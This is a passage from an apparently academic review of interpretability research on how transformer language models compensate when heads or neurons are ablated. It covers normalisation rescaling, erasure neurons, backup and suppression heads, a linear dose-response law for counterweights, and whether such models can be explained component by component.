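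The last bracket is the logit the answer would have if only the head's contribution changed. It is often much larger than the direct effect of any one head, so a small change of scale can offset much of the loss from removing a head. In the example at the start, a 2% change of scale adds 0.3 to a remaining logit of 15, which restores 60% of the head's contribution of 0.5.

Compensation of this kind requires $\sigma$ to fall, and there is a geometric reason why it usually does. The scale is proportional to the length of the final residual stream $r$. Taking out a vector $h$ changes the squared length to

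$$|r - h|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + |h|^2,$$

which is smaller than before whenever $r \cdot h$ is more than half of $|h|^2$. A head that strongly supports the answer tends to write in a similar direction to other components, so the overlap is large. A replacement taken from unrelated text rarely points the same way and doesn't restore the length. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined under resampling, on 99% under mean ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation.

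Rushing and Nanda's best-known result is that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They calculated this by dividing the rescaling term by the direct effect on each token, capping the ratio between 0 and 100%, and averaging. Without the cap, a few extreme ratios dominated the average. But the cap makes the average hard to interpret. It would also be 30% if rescaling exceeded the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest, and they point out that the figure could partly be read this way. They also sometimes describe it as a share of the compensation, which is a different quantity. If the model makes up for 60% of a head's direct effect, a rescaling term equal to 30% of the direct effect is half of the compensation.

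Whether rescaling counts as compensation depends on what one measures. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first. If the remaining logits are 15 for the answer and 14 for its closest rival, a factor of 1.02 adds 0.3 to the answer's logit but only 0.02 to its lead. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, so they compare the answer with a typical token rather than its closest rival. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that the raw logit could give the wrong sign for the damage from removing supporting components in GPT-2. Oskin therefore uses the answer's lead over its strongest competitor. Rescaling changes this lead too, but any shift shared by all the logits cancels out.

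Rescaling is a form of coupling, since every component affects $\sigma$ and $\sigma$ affects every component's contribution. But this influence passes through a single number, which depends only on the stream as a whole. Simon expected this kind of link between the subsystems of a nearly decomposable system. An experimenter can remove the coupling by freezing $\sigma$. Rescaling doesn't support the redundancy reading, because it involves no spare.

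### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M to see what happens inside that layer. On each of the 2% of tokens where the layer compensated most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. Usually this neuron lowered the correct answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole, however, nearly always supported the answer, and it added more support after the ablation.

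A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the most important neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Llama-7B is a partial exception to the erasure pattern, because only the first of its top compensating neurons was typically an erasure neuron. The rest presumably compensated by adding more rather than by erasing less.

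The neurons involved also differ between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This makes it hard to describe a head together with a fixed list of the neurons that oppose it. There may be only a few strong links at any one token, as near-decomposability requires, but the blocks of strongly linked components would have to change from text to text.

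Erasure neurons support the coupling reading because what they do depends on what other components have just written. McGrath and colleagues therefore suspect that MLP layers that perform erasure may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text.

### Many able heads and a shared signal

Rushing and Nanda give the most developed account of how something could step in. In their account, several heads can do the same job, and each reads a shared signal that indicates whether the job still needs doing. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis because it treats the residual stream as a draft of the prediction, which each layer refines. The heads are redundant, but the redundancy works through coupling, because each later head has to detect whether the job is finished. If a narrow signal is enough for this, one could describe each head fairly well alone and add a note about the signal.

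Some of their evidence comes from adding a head's output back into the stream it reads and running the model again. Some heads then contributed less, as expected if their output signals that the task is already done. In a clear example, the contribution of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell further as more of its output was added, which suggests a graded signal more than an on/off switch. Other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects. Part of the drop may have a more mundane cause. Each head reads a normalised stream, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else that reaches it.

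The rest of the support comes from the Mary-and-John task. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names on ordinary text, so they have the ability all along. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names, so both groups seem to respond to the same cue. But this transplant also erases everything the layers in between wrote, so it doesn't identify what had kept the backup heads from copying names.

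Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against their own hypothesis. Like the previous-token heads, the induction heads that continue repeated sequences don't appear to be compensated for when they are removed. Other jobs seem to need a circuit of several specialised heads working in sequence, which no single later head could replace. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be too basic, and others too complex, to depend on whichever head is available.

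Later results on the name task are another difficulty for the hypothesis that capable heads wait for a signal. If they did, the four backups most like the name movers should respond most, but in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements only one of them, head 10.6, clearly did. The hypothesis better fits the two suppressors that McDougall and colleagues described, although these need no separate "done" signal, because head 10.7 removes the prediction that head 11.10 would have reacted to.

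### How much suppression is there in an intact model?

Ahmad and colleagues point out that most of these studies found the compensating components only after deleting something else. In 2026, researchers looked for opposition while the model was running normally.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compares the vectors that different layers add to the stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers average about −0.2, and some pairs reach −0.4. The values would be around zero or above if each layer added new content or reinforced old content. Layers further apart don't show this opposition. It develops during training rather than being built into the architecture, since in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear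 by 21%. Most of it comes from MLP layers, which oppose both the attention and the MLP outputs just before them.

To test whether one layer causes the next layer's response, the study scaled the earlier layer's output, as the next layer reads it, from zero to double its normal strength. The next layer's opposition grew nearly in proportion. When the earlier output was missing, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the same direction as the missing output. Suppose the next layer's push along that direction is $p - qs$, where $s$ is the strength of the earlier output. A pure counterweight has $p = 0$, so it contributes nothing when $s = 0$. A positive $p$ means that the layer would supply some of the same content by itself, but a larger $q$ hides this in the intact model, where $s = 1$. When the earlier output is removed, such a layer both stops pushing back and steps in. The study notes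 that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. It also measured angles, not amounts, so its results don't give the values of $p$ and $q$.

The next layer responds differently to different parts of the earlier layer's output. The study used the next layer's derivatives to estimate how much that layer adds for each unit the earlier layer writes along a given direction. Where the correction was active, the values for the strongest directions clustered around −1 and +0.5. A value of −1 means the next layer cancels the content completely, so ablating the content would make no difference after that layer. At +0.5, the next layer adds another half, so ablation would remove one and a half times the content's own size. A single compensation figure for the whole layer combines these opposite effects.

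The study's untested explanation is that a layer promotes several candidates and the next layer, with more context, suppresses the wrong ones. For the last part of "1,808,202", one layer might promote "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might leave only "million". But neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't oppose each other in this way. GPT-2 small has the best-documented compensation of any model, so correction by the next layer can't be the general cause of compensation.

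Oskin measured the total opposition to a model's prediction. The units are single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, and each one pushes the predicted token's logit up or down. Across 18 models, the downward pushes added up to a median of seven times the net upward push. In a model with GPT-2 small's design that Oskin trained for the study, the ratio was about twenty. When Oskin removed that model's strongest supporting units, the logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

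Opposition produces compensation only if it changes, so the size of the opposing force in these results doesn't show that the answer survives because that force weakens. Oskin also found that little of the opposition is aimed at particular tokens. The test compared pairs of passages that shared their last four tokens but had different confident continuations. On at least 95% of pairs, the candidate that lost in one passage still had a positive net push there, and it lost because the winner's push was stronger, by a median of three to five logits. Removing the eight units that most opposed the loser let it win on 8 to 26% of pairs, and Oskin found that the same removal would have worked as well for any other token.

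That need not contradict copy suppression, because Oskin was looking for units that suppress one specific rival. Head 10.7 lowers the score of whichever earlier word the model is about to repeat, including the correct one. The passages also weren't chosen to contain words the model was about to repeat.

Oskin attributes most of the opposition to housekeeping, which means carrying information between layers and keeping it organised in a crowded stream. A fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for about three quarters of what a typical layer adds. Such a map could produce compensation without any components that specialise in opposing others. If it shrinks or rotates the stream, it opposes what earlier components wrote, so removing one of their contributions should also remove the matching part of the opposition. But Oskin fitted the map to differences between texts, so it may not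 predict how a layer responds to an ablation.

One of Oskin's results supports redundancy more directly. For a given prediction, Oskin searched for a small set of units that could produce the same token with every other unit at that position set to zero. The median set had eight units out of 46,080. A second search from a random starting point often found another set that worked, and in a fifth of those cases the two sets had no units in common. The model evidently has more than one way to produce the same token. But zeroing everything else also removes the opposition and most of the competition, so a set that works then might not take over if the usual units failed in an otherwise intact model.

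### Why would a model compensate at all?

Nobody ablates heads while a language model is in use, so the ability to survive ablation looks like wasted capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component, which they call "natural dropout". A network that tolerated such failures would do better during training, even if the tolerance never helped afterwards, so natural dropout would favour true spares. They present no evidence for this and mention that others have proposed a different cause, which is that many features are crowded into the same directions.

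Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose. Their normalisation result changed their minds about part of this repair, because rescaling follows from the arithmetic of the architecture. They suspect that some other compensation is also a side effect of putting the model in states it never normally encounters.

If suppression is useful in the intact model, we don't need a separate purpose to explain compensation. McDougall and colleagues suggest several reasons why training might produce suppressing heads. The heads may curb overconfidence, since removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. They may also correct naive copying. Words that have appeared once in a text are more likely to appear again, so a model may learn early on to repeat them too readily. A third possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to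 read tokens and to score them, which by itself pushes the model to repeat the current token. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing heads also occur, in weaker form, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the copying explanation by following the heads through training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) does something close to this with Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. For a period early in training, the models prefer "John". At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, and replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the margin for "Mary" by 0.80 logits. At this stage, the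 head that later does most to suppress "John" gave that name less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35% and 68% of the total improvement over training, depending on model size.

Copying therefore came first and suppression later, as the copying explanation predicts. This is only indirect evidence about compensation, because this head suppresses a wrong answer and the study didn't ablate the copying heads to see whether the suppression weakened. But if training fits a suppressor to copying heads that already exist, its output should depend on theirs, which would mean the heads were coupled from the start, with no spare involved.

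Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models often continued a sequence correctly even when some of its numbers were missing or wrong. In the 10-layer model, the corrupted positions had about twenty times as much influence as the clean ones at the first layer, but the clean positions had more by the third or fourth layer. Ablating all eight heads in a single layer hardly lowered accuracy when averaged across layers, though one layer could still matter without changing the average much.

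Garg and Beck rightly treat tolerance of corrupted sequences as a different problem from compensation after an ablation. A sequence that rises by two at every step repeats its rule many times, so the redundancy can be in the text even if the network has no spare components. Their training results are still relevant to natural dropout. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, the model could lose 90% of a sequence before its accuracy fell to half, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Exposure to damage can build tolerance, but nobody has shown that ordinary training breaks components often enough to have the same effect.

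## Is the response triggered by the damage, or was it there all along?

An ordinary ablation measures later components only twice, in the intact model and after the removal. Two measurements can't show whether a later component switched on because of the damage or had been responding to the removed component all along. To find out, an experimenter has to reduce the earlier component's signal in steps and measure the later component at each step. Ahmad and colleagues did this and concluded that compensation is a fixed coupling, already at work in the intact model, which ablation merely releases.

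### Turning the signal down in steps

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, like "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the opposite ones.

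Much of the verdict depends on just one MLP neuron in layer 18 in Llama, and on a pair of neurons in each of the other models. When Ahmad and colleagues gave these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement, the margin fell by 53 to 57%. In Llama it fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits, adding the true and false statements together. This swap reverses the core's signal rather than removing it. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the signal, removing the signal would lower the margin by only about a quarter.

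To describe anything between intact and reversed, they put every possible activation of a core neuron on one scale, the dose. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on the statement the model is reading, $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, and $m$ the midpoint of the two. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The intact model has a dose of +1. At a dose of 0, the neuron has the same value for both statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. At −1, it has the value that the intact model gives it for the other statement.

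### Where ordinary ablations land on the scale

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement, 1 on the false one, and 2.5 on average over the whole dataset. The formula gives a dose of $v - 2$ on the true statement and $2 - v$ on the false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Dataset mean | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
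| Resample from a similar true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a similar false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

All of these replacements are meant to remove the signal, but none gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it, depending on which statement the replacement comes from. Doses become extreme when a pair's activations are similar. If they were 2.1 and 1.9, the same mean of 2.5 would give doses of +5 and −5. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1 in their data.

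The two doses in each row add up to zero, so the errors cancel in the average if an experiment uses equal numbers of true and false statements and later components respond in proportion to the dose. They don't cancel for individual prompts. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the scatter in earlier measurements of compensation comes from random replacements delivering different doses.

### A straight line for each component

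To measure a later component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues used one intervention inside another. They first set the core to that dose on both statements of a pair. In this altered model, they recorded the component's activation on the partner statement, then ran the original statement again with the component's activation replaced by the recorded one. The contribution is the resulting fall in the margin, which is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

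This contribution is a total effect, but McGrath and colleagues added up changes in direct effects, so the sizes in the two studies aren't comparable.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution of a component $r$ follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The own term is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, when it gets information only from outside the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution changes per unit of dose. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight. For example, neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral has an own term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It opposes the verdict by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core's signal is gone, and hardly at all when the signal is reversed.

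They chose the components to test from the weights alone, looking for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". Of these, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it. They fitted a line for each at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate own terms for true and false statements. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. At the held-out doses of +½ and −½, the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

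The own term describes what a counterweight does when the signal is removed rather than reversed. It is negative in 33 of the 52, so at a dose of 0 these components still oppose the verdict, but less strongly, and do not start to support it. The counterweights also vary widely in importance. With the core reversed, one Gemma neuron restored about a fifth of the margin lost to the reversal, while the leading counterweight in Llama supplied under 2% of the margin that remained on true statements.

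The ratio of counterweights to relays probably doesn't generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task, read the answer at a single position, and considered only directions with a readable effect on the vocabulary. The base versions of the four models respond in the same way, so instruction tuning didn't create the coupling.

### What the weights and the normalisation add

If the coupling is a permanent feature of the network, the weights should show traces of it. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the vector the core writes aligns with the vectors the direction reads, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.73 over all 81 directions, and 0.55 to 0.82 within single models. Alignment without a connection wasn't enough to produce a large slope. One Qwen neuron aligns strongly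 with a core neuron but can't read its output because both are in the same layer, and its slope was about 1/68 of what the general trend predicts.

The alignment can therefore partly predict, without any ablation, which components will respond. But it doesn't give the sign of the slope, and it predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. It also can't distinguish a proportional response from a switch, because a spare that activates only when the core fails must also read the core's output.

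Rescaling by the final normalisation explains little here. In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the leading counterweights, and a positive scale factor can't turn opposition into support. Rushing and Nanda found a much larger share, which is compatible with this result because deleting a vector usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, whereas reversing the core's signal puts another vector in its place, and strong doses can increase the norm.

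### The name task on the same scale

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. The core was two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers and can respond, and seven of them fit the law, all with negative slopes.

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13 and head 10.2 at −0.08. Using a different intervention, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that 11.2 and 10.2 respond most among the backups and that 10.1 hardly responds. The seven include the third name mover, 10.0, and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues count as a backup although it isn't one of the usual eight.

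The count of seven depends on details of the method. All ten heads qualify under the convention that Ahmad and colleagues used for the true/false task. Under the convention that gives seven, leaving the intact dose out of the fit removes two of those heads and adds a layer 8 head that can't read the core.

Head 11.10 is the most informative exception. Its response to the two name movers fell and then rose. When Ahmad and colleagues dosed head 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became a nearly straight line and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. Head 10.7 had been absorbing much of the change before it reached 11.10, as expected from McDougall and colleagues' finding that 11.10 is a spare for 10.7. The slope between two components therefore depends on which other components can respond.

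### How a dormant backup fits the same law

A component with a negative slope need not oppose the answer in the intact model. Its intact contribution is $\mathrm{own} + \gamma$, since the intact dose is +1. If the own term equals $-\gamma$, the two cancel, and the law becomes

$$E_r(\lambda) = -\gamma_r\,(1 - \lambda).$$

With a slope of −1, this is the inhibited backup from the toy circuits, which rises from 0 to 1 as the signal disappears. Its coupling to the core is the same throughout, and it follows the same kind of straight line as a counterweight. But an experimenter who looked only at the intact model would call it dormant, and after removing the core would say that the damage had recruited it.

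Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral is almost exactly such a component. Its own term is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 without the core's signal. Its negative slope makes it one of the 52 counterweights, but on the fitted line its contribution does not oppose the verdict at any dose from intact to full reversal.

| Component | Own term | Slope | Intact | Signal removed |
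|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure counterweight | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4907 in Mistral | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| The eight GPT-2 backups together | 1.68 | −1.11 | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Steady duplicate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The row for the GPT-2 backups is a line through two points, the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured before and after setting the name movers to zero. A line fits any two points, so this doesn't test the law. But it shows that the two studies' descriptions of the same heads can be compatible. Gong and colleagues call these heads backups because they contribute more after the damage, and Ahmad and colleagues would call them counterweights for the same reason.

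The law's two numbers, the own term and the slope, also largely separate the claims of redundancy from those of strong coupling. A positive own term means the component could supply some of the answer without the core, as redundancy requires. A nonzero slope means its contribution depends on the core. Neuron 4907 has both in nearly equal measure, and a pure counterweight has only the slope.

The slope still doesn't prove coupling in the strict sense, because a component can become more important without changing its own output. In the smooth duplicates circuit, $y = x + b - xb$, removing $b$ lowers $y$ by $1 - x$. This gives an own term of 1 and a slope of −1, the same as for a dormant backup, although $b$ never changes. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether their components compute something different at each dose or whether later parts of the network use them differently.

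### Would a threshold have shown up?

A component triggered only by damage would stay at its resting level as the core's signal weakened, until the signal fell below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is half strength and the component responds in proportion below it. Fitting a line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, as Ahmad and colleagues did, gives the following.

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
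| Threshold response | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fitted line | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.42 |

At the two held-back doses, the line explains 83% of the variance, within the reported 65 to 91%. Its error is 19% of the response's range at +½ and 3% at −½, an average of 11%, compared with the median error of 9% that Ahmad and colleagues report. The overall figures therefore don't rule out thresholds of this kind in many of the components.

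The evidence is much better for the four counterweights studied most closely, one in each model. The largest prediction error at the held-back doses was between 1.4 and 2.4% of the range in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and 7.2% in Gemma. A threshold at half strength would have produced an error of 19%. So, on average over prompts, these neurons respond gradually as the signal weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that adding a curved term to the fit hardly changes the slopes. This is weak evidence about thresholds, because their doses are symmetric around zero, so a bend in the curve would have almost no effect on the best-fitting slope. A more direct comparison is evidence against a strictly straight line, since a quadratic curve reduced the misfit at the held-back doses by a factor of about six. They accept that their test shows the response is smooth but doesn't show that a straight line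 is better than other smooth curves.

Averaging over prompts could also hide thresholds entirely. A component might switch from 0 to 1 at a single dose on each prompt, with the switching doses spread evenly between −1 and +1 across prompts. At dose $\lambda$, it would have switched on for a share $(1 - \lambda)/2$ of the prompts, so its average would be a straight line with an own term of ½ and a slope of −½, even though it never responds gradually on any prompt. The fitted points are averages over hundreds of pairs, so this case would look the same as a proportional response.

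The architecture allows both a response that was there all along and one triggered by the damage. Each MLP neuron in the four models multiplies a linear reading of the stream by a gate, which is nearly closed when another reading is strongly negative. While the gate stays steadily open, the neuron's output changes roughly in proportion to what the core writes. A dose that opens or closes the gate would produce a more switch-like response.

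Neuron 13669 in layer 31 of Mistral comes closest to showing a threshold. On true statements, its contribution rises only from −1.93 to −1.47 as the dose goes from +1 to −1, then rises to +0.23 as the dose goes from −1 to −3. It was also the only sizeable component whose line predicted its contribution at the held-back doses no better than the average did. Most other responses level off beyond full reversal, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

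The models with two core neurons offer another hint. If later components responded to each core neuron independently and in proportion, the effect of dosing both would equal the sum of the separate effects. In Mistral, the joint effect at full reversal was larger than the sum. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the second neuron still carries when they dose only the first. A threshold on the combined signal could also explain it. In Gemma, though, the joint effect (0.43) was smaller than the sum of the separate effects (0.47).

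Two results on the name task also suggest a graded response. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one after another, and the backups' response grew with each removal. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved a head's output toward its value on another prompt, its interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Both results are also averages over prompts, so they have the same limitation.

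### What recruitment and release still disagree about

Neither camp thinks the network has a special mechanism for detecting damage. The weights are the same before and after an ablation, and a later component can respond only to its input from the residual stream. A response that begins only past a threshold would be as permanent a feature of the network as a linear one. The camps still dispute whether some components are inactive in all normal use and respond only to conditions that an ablation creates. Ahmad and colleagues call this "genuine gating" and concede that their results do not rule it out.

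Even a clear threshold wouldn't show that a component is purely a reserve, because the strength of the core's signal varies across ordinary prompts. If the signal often falls below the threshold in normal use, the model already uses the "dormant" component on those prompts. Whether a component counts as dormant then depends on the prompts the experimenter chose.

The two camps also disagree about whether one has to ablate the core to find the compensating components. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can miss a dormant backup. In their proof, removing the backup has an effect of $1 - q$, where $q$ is the strength of the main signal, so the effect is zero only when $q$ is exactly 1. At $q = 0.9$, it is already 0.1. The proof also doesn't cover comparisons between the weights of two components, which Ahmad and colleagues use to predict the size of the coupling.

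The two studies may not remove the same thing. The dose scale changes only what differs between two paired prompts. On the name task, the core still writes name information at every dose, and only the balance between "Mary" and "John" shifts. A backup that turns on only when no name has been written would therefore stay off. Zero ablation, which Gong and colleagues used, also removes the name information that the two prompts share.

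That might explain why head 10.6's direct contribution tripled after Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, but its slope on the dose scale was within two standard errors of zero. It can't be the whole explanation, because 10.6 also became more important when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from prompts about other people. But they replaced all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues dosed only two.

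### Do unnatural activations create some of the effect?

An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and later components might behave there in ways unrelated to their normal function. The dose scale shows part of this problem. Between −1 and +1, a core neuron's activation stays between its values on the two real statements. Beyond −1, the experimenter amplifies the opposite signal past anything an input would produce.

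Many of the most dramatic changes happen outside the natural range. The leading counterweight in Qwen, summed over true and false statements, goes from −5.7 in the intact model to +8.7 at a dose of −7. At full reversal it is still at −1.0, so it never supports the verdict within the natural range. Of the 53 components for which Ahmad and colleagues could locate a change of sign, 32 changed only beyond full reversal. The evidence that components switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it therefore comes largely from activations that don't occur in practice. The slopes don't depend on those doses, since Ahmad and colleagues fitted them inside the natural range.

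Uncontrolled ablations can reach the same range of doses without the experimenter noticing. With a slope of −0.4, removing the core's signal should raise a component's contribution by 0.4. In the earlier example, zero ablation has a dose of −2 on the true statement, which would raise the contribution by 1.2 if the line continued that far. On the false statement, the same ablation would lower it by 0.4. An experiment that used only true statements would measure three times the real compensation.

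Staying between −1 and +1 doesn't make the whole state natural either. At −1, the core neuron has its value for a false statement while the rest of the stream still comes from a true one. Ahmad and colleagues also checked their results with a perturbation they trained to flip the verdict. Of the 31 directions they compared, 15 began to support the verdict under this perturbation, the core swap, and both combined, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one procedure. But the trained perturbation also pushes the model outside its normal range, so it can't show that the responses occur in ordinary use.

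Gong and colleagues measured one such side effect, rescaling by normalisation, for the GPT-2 backups. When they held the final and intermediate normalisation factors at their values in the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling therefore inflates the apparent response to an ablation, especially among heads that aren't backups, but it doesn't explain most of the backups' response.

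## What does each reading mean for explaining a model component by component?

A component-by-component explanation assumes that each part tends to do the same thing whatever the rest of the model is doing, as in the claim "Head 9.9 copies names". It also assumes that the behaviour of the whole model follows from these tendencies and a fairly short list of links between the parts. Redundancy leaves both assumptions mostly intact but makes the tendencies harder to measure. Strong coupling casts doubt on the first assumption, and how much doubt depends on whether the coupling is simple enough to describe.

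### When is a whole the sum of its parts?

In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1997) sets four conditions that a property of a system must meet for the whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. The property must stay the same when similar parts trade places, change only in amount when parts are added or removed, and stay the same when the system is taken apart and its pieces are regrouped. The parts also must not help or hinder each other in ways that affect the property. The mass of a pile of stones, for example, meets all four conditions.

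The logit of the answer also meets these conditions, as long as every component's output and the final normalisation stay fixed. It is then a plain sum, and grouping the terms by head or by layer gives the same total. The conditions fail once the components can respond to changes in one another, so the components don't form an aggregate even though their direct effects do. Moving a head to another layer changes its input, and a suppressing head counteracts the heads it reads from.

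Few interesting systems are aggregates, but a system doesn't have to be an aggregate to be explained part by part. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguish decomposable systems from integrated ones. The parts of a decomposable system interact, but what each part does depends mainly on its own make-up, so one can study it alone. In an integrated system, the organisation of the whole helps to determine what each part does, for instance because the parts correct one another. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* describes the two kinds as regions of a continuum. It requires the parts to be context-independent, meaning that their properties don't change when someone takes the system apart.

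It also quotes the biologist Richard Levins on systems whose subsystems evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". A transformer could well be such a system, because its weights all change together during training.

### If the parts are redundant

Under redundancy, each part keeps doing much the same thing when others are removed. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 in GPT-2 small push toward "Mary" about equally hard with or without the name movers, so "copies names" is a fair description of them in both cases. Removing redundant parts one at a time can make all of them look unimportant, but ablating them in groups solves this problem.

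*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how much ablating one head at a time can miss. It studies how models answer questions about images when the image contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the model's answer, no single removal did. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

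The study calls this redundancy, but single removals lowered the margin of the promoted answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. A count of changed answers, like accuracy, can make heads look redundant when their effects simply add up. Group ablation is the right remedy in either case. There are far too many possible groups to test them all, so an experimenter needs a way to guess which parts belong together. One option is conditional ablation, a search for heads that matter more once a known group is gone.

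### If the parts are strongly coupled

Under strong coupling, the descriptions of individual components are themselves wrong. For example, no single number describes what head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, does for the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that ablating it in the intact model raises the margin for "Mary" by 1.25. The increase is only 0.62 if they first ablate one of the heads that steer the name movers away from "John". If they first ablate the name movers, ablating 10.7 lowers the margin by 0.27.

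An experimenter can handle this by treating the coupled group as one unit. The name movers, their suppressors and their backups would get a single entry, such as "promotes the name that appears once". To choose such units, Wimsatt suggests in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) drawing the boundaries of parts where his conditions hold best. However, the single entry no longer explains how the group works inside. For the name task, even a boundary around all 26 heads of the circuit has strong links crossing it.

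The alternative, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues favour, is to report the coupling as a finding. They borrow the idea from epidemiology, citing a study of a stomach infection in which alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. A single figure for the effect of alcohol would be wrong for both groups, so a good report gives the effect for each group.

Does a fixed linear coupling, of the kind Ahmad and colleagues propose, still permit a part-by-part account? Suppose that every component's contribution is its own term plus a fixed multiple of each earlier contribution:

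$$c_j = o_j + \sum_{i \text{ before } j} \gamma_{ji}\, c_i.$$

Given the $o_j$ and $\gamma_{ji}$, we can calculate what happens when we remove any set of components. These terms describe the model component by component, although each component's description includes which earlier components it responds to as well as what it supplies by itself.

The links have to be direct, though. Suppose $x = 1$, a first suppressor is $n = -0.7x$, and a second suppressor is $m = -0.5x - 0.5n$. If $x$ varies and both suppressors respond, $m$ changes by −0.15 for each unit of $x$, because $n$ offsets most of the change. With $n$ frozen, the slope is −0.5, and only this slope measures the direct link from $x$ to $m$. Head 11.10 seems to behave like $m$, since its response to the name movers became steeper once head 10.7 could no longer offset the change.

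Linearity makes a coupled system predictable without making it separable. An account of the system is short only if most of the coefficients are close to zero or fall into blocks. *On Reverse Engineering* conflates predictability with separability when it counts systems with linearisable interactions as nearly decomposable. By Simon's standard, a coefficient of −0.7 is a strong link even if the interaction is linear.

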